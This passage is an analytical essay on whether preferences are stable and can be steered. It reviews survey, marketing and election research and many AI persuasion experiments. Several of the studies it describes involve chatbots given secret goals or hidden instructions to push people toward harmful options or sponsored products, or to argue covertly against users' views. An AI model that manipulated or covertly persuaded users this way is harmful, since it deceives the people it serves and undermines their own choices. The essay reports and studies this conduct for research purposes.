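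Researchers have a similar dispute about life satisfaction, which 2,390 American adults rated from 0 to 10 in three surveys about nine years apart. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, found that 38% of people correctly predicted the size of their change, 26% expected too much change and 36% too little. They emphasised that most people were accurate or expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed a larger sample from the same surveys and found that people underestimated the size of their change by an average of 0.15 points, which would make little difference to a planner.

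In Harris and Busseri's data, people's satisfaction in the third survey had a correlation of 0.36 with what they had predicted in the second, but 0.52 with how satisfied they were at the time of the second. A planner trying to predict later satisfaction would therefore have done better to ask people about their current satisfaction than about their expectations.

### Brands that move house with the shopper

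Shopping records can show how people's preferences change without relying on what they remember or predict. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) combines the grocery purchases of about 38,000 American households with a survey of where their members had lived. The most popular brands vary by region. When a household moves, it immediately faces the same shops, prices and advertisements as its new neighbours, so any remaining difference in the brands it buys probably comes from its past.

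When people moved to a new region, about 60% of the gap between their old region's purchases and the new region's closed immediately. The other 40% took more than twenty years to shrink by half, and some of it remained after fifty years.

Suppose one brand of coffee has 70% of sales where a group of migrants used to live and 30% where they live now. The brand's share of the migrants' purchases would fall from 70% to 46% right after they moved, and then take more than twenty years to reach 38%. The first drop needn't reflect a change in preferences, since the migrants may just be buying what the new shops stock and promote. The slow decline looks more like a change of taste, or what Stigler and Becker would call a change in consumption capital.

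Records from a household that has never moved can't separate these two influences, because both favour the local brand. Bronnenberg and colleagues calculate that brand preferences create large barriers for new entrants, so a better coffee might sell poorly for years because people grew up with another one. A planner who cut production of whatever sold badly might drop the better coffee too soon.

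### Attitudes to risk and waiting

Economists often treat people's willingness to take risks and to wait for a larger reward as more basic than their tastes for particular goods. If these two preferences were fixed, a planner could measure them once and use them to predict choices about savings, insurance and careers.

How stable preferences look depends on how researchers measure them. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, and repeated them with 109 of the participants six months later. People's descriptions of their own attitudes were fairly stable, but their behaviour in games and gambles was much less so. Six months is a short time for so many people to change their attitudes to risk, so the games were probably noisy measures and a worse guide than people's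 own descriptions.

Attitudes to risk change with age in a fairly regular way. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen et al., 2017) used large Dutch and German panels and found that willingness to take risks falls steadily until about age 65, then more slowly. A planner could allow for this change knowing only people's ages.

Over two years, Meier and Sprenger (2015, *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*) offered about 1,400 people choices between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later. The overall pattern of choices stayed the same, although some individuals' choices changed. Changes in income or family circumstances, which the researchers could check against tax records, did not explain whose choices changed.

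### Whether a political system shapes what people want

If an economic system influences what people want, planners will find it harder to treat preferences as given and design the economy around them. Germany is an unusually good place to test whether it does, because East and West Germans lived under different systems for about 45 years and have shared one since 1990.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a German household panel that asked people in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people needing care. In 1997, people from the East were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar people from the West to say that this was mainly or entirely the state's job. Self-interest explains part of the gap, because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest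 of the country. Controlling for those transfers removed about a quarter of the gap.

The gap was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975, but 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln take this as evidence that longer exposure to communism had a larger effect. But about three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most eager to leave. That could also have widened the gap among the oldest, who were adults when leaving was still possible.

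Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a gap caused only by such departures would be permanent, whereas this one shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points in five years. About two-thirds of the convergence came from individuals changing their answers, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. At that rate, the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

The convergence did not continue at that rate. When the panel survey repeated the questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed further, but mostly because younger generations had replaced older ones. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, there was no significant convergence after 2002. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, opinions about support for the sick would take nearly another century to converge. This slowdown weakens the reply about departures, since some of the gap now looks close to permanent. It also shows that projecting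 a change in preferences from two surveys is risky.

Beliefs may explain some of the difference. People from the East were 11 points more likely to think that social conditions determine a person's opportunities, but taking this into account reduced the gap in support for the state only slightly. Beliefs about inequality may matter more. *Inequality Perceptions, Distributional Norms, and Redistributive Preferences in East and West Germany* reports that the two groups differed much more in how unequal they thought incomes were than in how unequal they thought incomes should be. Yet East and West Germans who agreed on both questions still differed in their support for redistribution, so these beliefs can't explain the whole gap.

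The difference between East and West Germans may also depend on whether the question mentions the cost. Pfarr, Schmid and Ulrich (2017), in *East and West Germans' Attitudes and Preferences Regarding the Welfare State*, surveyed 1,538 Germans in 2012. East and West Germans still gave different answers to an ordinary question about redistribution. But the researchers found no difference between the two groups' preferences when respondents chose between the existing welfare system and alternatives with different taxes, total spending and beneficiaries.

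A planner who relied on the first question might therefore design different welfare systems for two populations that would accept much the same trade-offs. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the survey presumably included only a few hundred East Germans, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Schooling can change political opinions more quickly. China introduced a new high school politics curriculum between 2004 and 2010, in different years in different provinces. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this timing to compare about 2,000 Peking University students who had studied either the old or the new textbooks. Students who had studied the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets.

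The first two results concern beliefs about how China is governed. Scepticism about markets could be a belief about how well they work, a wish to have fewer of them, or both. The evidence that the curriculum changed students' behaviour was mixed. The study is therefore good evidence that a government can change students' beliefs, but weaker evidence that it can change their preferences. These students had also done exceptionally well in school, so they may have absorbed the textbooks more thoroughly than most students would.

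### Choices that change the person choosing

Some choices can change a person's preferences much faster than a political system does. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience may teach someone something they could not learn any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. It may also change what they care about. Paul argues that having a child usually does both.

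This causes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value to the person).

A couple deciding whether to have a child may know the probabilities quite well, but the value of being parents depends largely on what it would be like for them, which Paul argues they can't know beforehand. They may also rank travel above family life now and reverse that ranking once the child arrives, and the expected-value formula doesn't specify which ranking to use.

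Paul's argument is about how people should decide, but it also implies a limit on what a planner can learn from a couple's past behaviour. Ten years of receipts might show how much the couple like restaurants and long-haul flights, but could not directly reveal how they will rank those things as parents, because that ranking doesn't exist yet.

The obvious reply is to look at other people. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that we can estimate the value of experiences we haven't had, for example by asking people who have had them. This reply is even stronger for a planner, who needs only a forecast. The planner can predict from the receipts of a million earlier couples that new parents will buy nappies and fewer restaurant meals, even if this couple cannot imagine it.

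Paul responds that someone who makes such a decision from statistics gives up deciding from their own point of view. This is a serious worry for the couple but not for someone forecasting demand for nappies. Forecasts based on other people's experience still have limits. Parents differ, so even if most are happy with their choice, this couple might not be. Most parents also chose to have children, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how people who decided against it would have felt. And forecasters have no experience to draw on for something no one has tried, such as the first camera phone before its release.

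As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the planner could not use a forecast to settle which ranking to serve. Here the couple might approve of either home afterwards, because a house by a school might encourage them to have the child and a small flat near the theatre might discourage them.

### How quickly the records go out of date

With only two surveys taken years apart, researchers can't tell a real change from a careless answer or a bad day, but a third survey can help. In Harris and Busseri's data, people's life satisfaction correlated at 0.46 between the first and second surveys and at 0.52 between the second and third. If all the changes in people's answers had been lasting and had happened at a steady rate, the correlation between the first and third surveys would have been about 0.46 × 0.52, or 0.24. It was 0.45, which means that much of the change must have been temporary.

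A standard way to estimate how much is to treat each answer as a lasting level plus temporary noise of the same size in every survey. The lasting share of the variation between people is then

(0.46 × 0.52) / 0.45 ≈ 0.53.

On this estimate, nearly half the variation in a single survey was noise. The lasting part changed slowly, with a correlation of about 0.85 (0.45/0.53) over eighteen years. Life satisfaction is not a preference, but a planner could use the same method to measure how quickly records of preferences go out of date.

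The average hardly changed, from 7.91 in the first survey to 7.98 in the second and 7.94 in the third, although about two-thirds of people ended up higher or lower than they began. Quoidbach and colleagues compare this to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height stays about the same while each one goes up and down. If individual changes cancel out in this way, old records can remain useful for forecasting totals long after they have become a poor guide to individuals.

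How quickly a record becomes outdated also depends on what it measures. Brand preferences and opinions about the welfare state can last for decades, so old data about them may still be useful. Purchases that depend on what the local shop stocks can change on the day someone moves, and a new baby can change a household's spending within a week. A ten-year-old record of a household whose life has hardly changed might be a better guide to what it buys now than last month's receipts are for a couple who have just become parents.

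When a household moved or had a child, a planner could update its forecast using records of other households that had done the same. But as Lucas's critique implies, there would be no recent records of households going through the switch to a central system.

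## How far one conversation can move a person

Opinions about the welfare state took decades to converge in Germany, but people may change faster when someone tries to change them. Several recent experiments have measured how far a chatbot can move someone in a single conversation. Afterwards the person may believe something new, rank options differently, or do something they would not otherwise have done. Only a new ranking is a change of preference. New information can change a choice without changing the ranking, as when Sam found out that the avocado cream was wasabi.

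### Changing a choice with selected facts

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players tried to get a simple program to choose a particular one of three policies. The program scored each policy using fixed values and whatever facts it had, so players could persuade it only by supplying information, not through flattery or emotional appeals.

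In one game, the program initially chose policy C. The persuader could win by disclosing that policy A would speed up AI development, which counted for A under the program's values, and that C would weaken safety controls, which counted against C. The program then chose A. It would have chosen policy B if the persuader had also disclosed that B would increase both development speed and public trust. Everything the persuader disclosed was true and the program's values never changed, yet it chose a policy it would have rejected with full information.

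A planner could steer shoppers in the same way by choosing which true facts to put on the label. The shoppers' purchases would then poorly predict what they would buy if they knew everything the planner knew.

### Chatbots against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest contest between human and AI persuaders, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, compared with a non-political chat, and how many more points AI moved them.

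| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

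Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. In the next experiment they moved people 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and AI still moved people 4.1 points more than they did.

AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. The difference between them was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Without those limits, AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

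Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI was more persuasive because it fit more factual claims into each conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

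People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something they think can't be persuaded.

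This complicates the explanation based on claims. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to AI, but participants rated the slowed AI as more human. They may therefore have argued with it more, which could explain some of the lead it lost.

It is hard to say whether these conversations changed preferences. Someone's support for a policy depends on what they think it would do and on how much they care about the results, and a single rating combines the two. The importance of factual claims suggests that much of the change was in beliefs.

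### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About 14% of AI's effect remained, although the margin of error runs from roughly 3% to 26%.

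An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% every month, about 0.01% of it would have remained after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

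A conversation can have a lasting effect on a person without changing their preferences. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo presented tailored evidence to 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20%. Whether a conspiracy took place is a question of fact, so this is a change of belief, however long it lasts. An effect can also fade because people forget what they heard, without any change in what they care about.

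### Getting people to act

Campaigners and companies usually want people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant giving a name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. The two experiments included 14,779 people in total. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

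The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

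These correlations compare persuasion strategies, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are also imprecise, because all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Most of the additional signers therefore seem to have acted on a preference they already held. A planner who measured demand for the policy by counting signatures would overestimate how much it had grown, because the main change was that more of the policy's existing supporters had signed.

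The fourth experiment with human persuaders also measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave this time.

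### Steering purchases

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could lead people to choose badly. The 233 participants considered imaginary problems that were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four from 1 to 10, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

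One chatbot tried to help the participant. Another had a secret goal. It scored 100 points if the participant chose a particular harmful option, 50 if they chose either of the other harmful options, and none if they chose the good one. A third had the same goal and also had a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the secretly motivated chatbot, 59.6% with the one that also had a list of tactics, and 28.3% with the helpful one. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Adding the tactics therefore did not make people switch more often. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for the secretly motivated chatbot (62.3%) and the helpful one (35.8%), but the reported effect size of 0.68 fits the figures given here.

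Sabour and colleagues describe these results as shifts in preferences, but the financial problems can hardly show that. Participants chose for an imaginary user with a stated budget and needs. If they switched to a tracker whose subscription fees would exceed the budget, the user's needs had not changed, but the chatbot had misled them about which tracker met those needs. Their choices also had no real consequences, so they may have deferred to the chatbot more readily than they would with their own money.

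*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the best experiment on real products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They gave a random fifth of the books a hidden "sponsored" label, so someone choosing without guidance would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

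| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Labels hardly helped. With them, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the openly promotional chatbot without labels noticed any bias. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot added warnings about the other books or described them dully.

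Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people who had just gone along with the chatbot should have been more likely to take the dollar. That is reasonable, but most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. They can't have wanted the book very much, and people with no strong favourite are easier to redirect.

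Participants could choose again after learning which books the researchers had promoted. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. So roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after being persuaded now gave it up, presumably because they no longer trusted what the chatbot had told them about it. This part of the effect looks like a change of belief. The rest could be a belief that people still held after learning about the promotion, or a real liking for the book, and they could find out which only by reading it.

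### What would count as a changed preference

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, which Google DeepMind researchers ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the health experiments, participants chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. A chatbot instructed to manipulate people reversed their stated preferences more often than information cards did, but it did not significantly change whether they would give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. In the financial experiments, chatbots changed both how people said they would invest and whether they staked a bonus on it.

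The supplements are a good illustration of why belief and preference are hard to separate. Suppose one sleeping pill, Strong, works on 90% of nights but leaves people groggy on 30% of mornings, and another, Mild, works on 60% of nights and never causes grogginess. Someone scores each pill as

score = chance of sleeping − k × chance of grogginess,

where k is how much a groggy morning matters compared with a good night. A woman with a k of 2 gives Strong 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and Mild 0.6, so she chooses Mild.

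A chatbot could get her to switch in two ways. It could convince her that Strong causes grogginess on only 10% of mornings, which raises its score to 0.7 while her k stays at 2. Or it could convince her that a groggy morning hardly matters, which lowers her k to 0.5 and raises Strong's score to 0.75, even though she still expects to be groggy on 30% of mornings. Her purchase record would be the same in both cases.

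To tell them apart, a researcher could give her the correct figures and ask her to choose again. She would go back to Mild if only her belief had changed, but stay with Strong if her k had changed. The evidence for a change in k would be stronger if, several weeks later, she still chose differently from people who had never used the chatbot, and if she had become more willing to take a hay fever tablet that causes drowsiness. None of these experiments included all three checks. Salvi and colleagues came closest to the first, but they told people which books the chatbot had promoted, not which of its descriptions were misleading.

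*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that a single session can change a person's values. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts that a participant had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those rated below 5. The average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 for the first group of acts and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the second. Two weeks later, both changes remained and were, if anything, slightly larger. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms barely changed.

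The acts stayed the same throughout, so new facts are less likely to explain the changed ratings here than for books or policies. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, though with so few participants the size of the effect remains uncertain. People's views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently, although someone who had really come to see nepotism as less serious might be expected to want a lighter punishment.

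### Whether it helps to know the person

The evidence suggests that persuasion depends much more on knowing the subject than on knowing the person, so a planner who can't predict individuals may still be able to steer them. In 2025 experiments with 76,977 people and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots personal information, including the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, facts such as age and party. This increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points, and by less than 1 point with every method they tried. Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence increased it by 2.3 points.

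The best-known result on the other side comes from an earlier experiment by Salvi and others, cited in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). When GPT-4 had people's personal details, its odds of increasing their agreement were 81.7% higher than those of human debaters. That figure combines the advantage of using GPT-4 instead of a human with the advantage of having personal details.

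In Moore and colleagues' game, OpenAI's model o3 persuaded a program 65% of the time when it could see the program's values and what it already knew, but only 6% of the time when it had to find these out by asking. The researchers then replaced the program with people, whom they paid to choose according to assigned values. With people, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without seeing those values, and seeing them made no significant difference. Human persuaders succeeded about a third of the time either way. The experiment had only 184 usable games, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the values, but people were evidently open to arguments that had no effect on the program.

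A chatbot can also tailor its persuasion without stored data about a person, by using what they say during the conversation. In the e-book experiment, the promotional chatbots often linked a sponsored book to something the reader had just told them, and readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in those conversations.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies, while appeals tailored to a different sort of person from the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. A planner who relied on digital twins as inaccurate as those in the mega-study would often mismatch messages and people in this way, and might do better by sending everyone the same message.

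Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people who trusted AI more, or were more agreeable or extraverted, were more likely to change their opinions, but that convictions generally changed little, even after repeated arguments. The "only" in the title seems too strong, because in the contest with human persuaders, AI was significantly more persuasive in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined.

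Personalisation could still matter more over a longer relationship, in which people might come to rely on a chatbot that remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. How close people felt to it and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. The study was short and did not measure persuasion. Testing whether repeated contact keeps a changed opinion from fading would take field experiments lasting weeks.

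These results make it easier to reconcile the claim that people's wants are too hidden for a planner to learn with the claim that a planner could steer them. A chatbot that knew only the subject, and nothing about the person, moved people's opinions by about 13 points on average. A central system could therefore be poor at predicting what individual households want and still influence their choices effectively, at least for a few weeks.

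## What advertising, campaigns and feeds do to whole populations

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose, but anyone who wants to influence a whole population has to reach people who are busy with something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone), and those views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the same subject moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

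### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Researchers built a general-purpose assistant and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who signed up spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, it was to argue against that person's view of basic income in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation.
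- 632 people kept the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but most of those conversations gave the chatbot no opening to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to every participant's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Subjects such as immigration and abortion would have offered even fewer openings, since they came up in about 0.3% and 0.04% of conversations, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday money and work.

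The lack of openings explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it was about 0.07 standard deviations each (0.034/0.51), still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. The most likely reason is that each mention was so short. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one.

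The timing of the surveys also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many people in the stealth group had last heard the argument weeks earlier. They cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the stealth effect was so small, and nobody knows how much of either effect lasted. If the open conversation's effect faded over ten months as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain.

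The stealth group rated their assistant as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary assistant rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make the persuasion easier for users and outside auditors to detect.

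That conclusion seems right for a company with competitors, though it rests on one issue. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so a more familiar controversy would probably have produced a smaller effect. But they also kept the chatbot's persuasion mild so that users would not notice it. A central system that ran the only assistant could raise a subject every day, and annoyed users could not switch to another.

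The stealth chatbot changed the views of about one person in a hundred on whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, although the margin of error includes zero. If a planner pushed everyone in a large population in the same direction, even a shift that small would add up, as shared forecasting errors do.

### What television advertising sells

Television advertisers face the same shortage of attention and have paid for decades to overcome it. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how much advertising raised sales of 288 brands of packaged supermarket goods.

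Simply comparing sales with the amount of advertising would exaggerate advertising's effect, because companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. Shapiro and colleagues therefore compared sales at the same stores over time, allowing for seasons, prices and national trends. They relied on the fact that the exact week in which a town sees more advertisements for a brand is partly a matter of chance, because companies buy as much as 80% of television advertising long in advance and fill in the rest with whatever slots are left.

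The results are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%, counting later purchases as well as immediate ones. The average was 0.023 and the median 0.014. Doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1.6% at the average elasticity (2^0.023 ≈ 1.016) and by about 1% at the median. For two-thirds of the brands, the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. Reviews of earlier published studies had put the average above 0.15. At 0.15, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 11%.

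More than 80% of the brands would have made more money by advertising less in a given week. This weakens Galbraith's argument from the size of advertising budgets, since companies evidently spend a lot on advertisements that don't pay for themselves. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers overestimate what advertising does and that others fear for their careers if someone shows it to be unprofitable.

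Viewers already knew most of these brands, so the results may not apply to a product nobody has heard of. The calculation also counts effects for only a year. If advertising helped to form the brand loyalties that Bronnenberg and colleagues found to last for decades, this method would miss most of advertising's influence.

The effect of an advertisement can be almost impossible to detect, even when the advertisement is profitable. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large online experiments, most of them reaching millions of customers, by American retailers and brokerages. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that appeared to break even might therefore have lost half its cost or made a profit of the same size.

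Advertising's effect on sales is hard to measure because people's spending varies so much. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose a shop's customers spend £10 each on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of £100. The advertisement costs 10p per person, and the shop keeps half of every extra pound it takes. The campaign breaks even if customers spend an extra 20p on average, which is 2% of sales but only 0.002 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the shop would need nearly four million people who saw the advertisement and as many who didn't.

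A central system would have enough customers to run experiments and could learn which displays and messages shift demand by 2%. Few shops have that many customers, so most retailers would have to guess.

### Votes

Elections are another test of mass persuasion, because campaigns spend heavily and people choose on a known date. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, in which an experienced organisation canvassed door to door. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election moved votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading of the evidence is one in 175. The average effect in their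 own experiments was zero.

Contact earlier in the year seemed to work better. Its immediate effect averaged about 2 points, although that estimate was uncertain too. In the few studies that measured the effect again later, it had disappeared.

Kalla and Broockman think campaigns can sway voters. In referendums and other ballot measures, where options carry no party label, campaign contact moved votes by about 3.2 points. They argue that near a general election, voters have already heard both sides and can rely on the party label, so one more leaflet adds very little. It is less likely that rival campaigns cancelled each other out, because the opposing side could not tell which voters were in the experiment and so could not target replies at them alone.

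(The finding concerns what happens when campaigns contact people. It doesn't show that votes would stay the same if a candidate changed position or if every newspaper changed its coverage.)

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times what they had spent in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls. They did worse. Late polls had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, and Democrats were on track to win it by about 14 (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*).

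That fits the view that the ads did little, but polling errors can't separate persuasion from other causes. Morris thinks pollsters mostly reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. Among people in his own surveys who said they would definitely vote, Democrats led by 15.2 points, close to the result. An error about turnout isn't evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Ads that won people over in September would also have affected the October polls, so they could have worked without causing a gap between the polls and the result. We also can't observe the same election without the ads, and Republicans might have lost it by even more.

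A few campaigns used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a West Virginia Democrat who dislikes AI but adopted it to help voters feel listened to. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign 1.7% of the voters who received such texts replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. If those long conversations had been as persuasive as the open conversation about basic income, which moved about 21 people in every 100, they would have persuaded only about one in 2,800 to one in 1,400 of the voters the campaign texted.

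### Feeds

Social media users open the app themselves and the company decides what they see first, so it doesn't have to win their attention for each message. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) summarises three of these experiments. One removed reshared posts, another showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and the third showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm. None had a significant effect on polarisation or on how people rated the candidates.

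*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment that removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election. Among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, the removal had no detectable effect on turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements were aimed at the party's own supporters and many asked for money, so they were unlikely to change anyone's vote.

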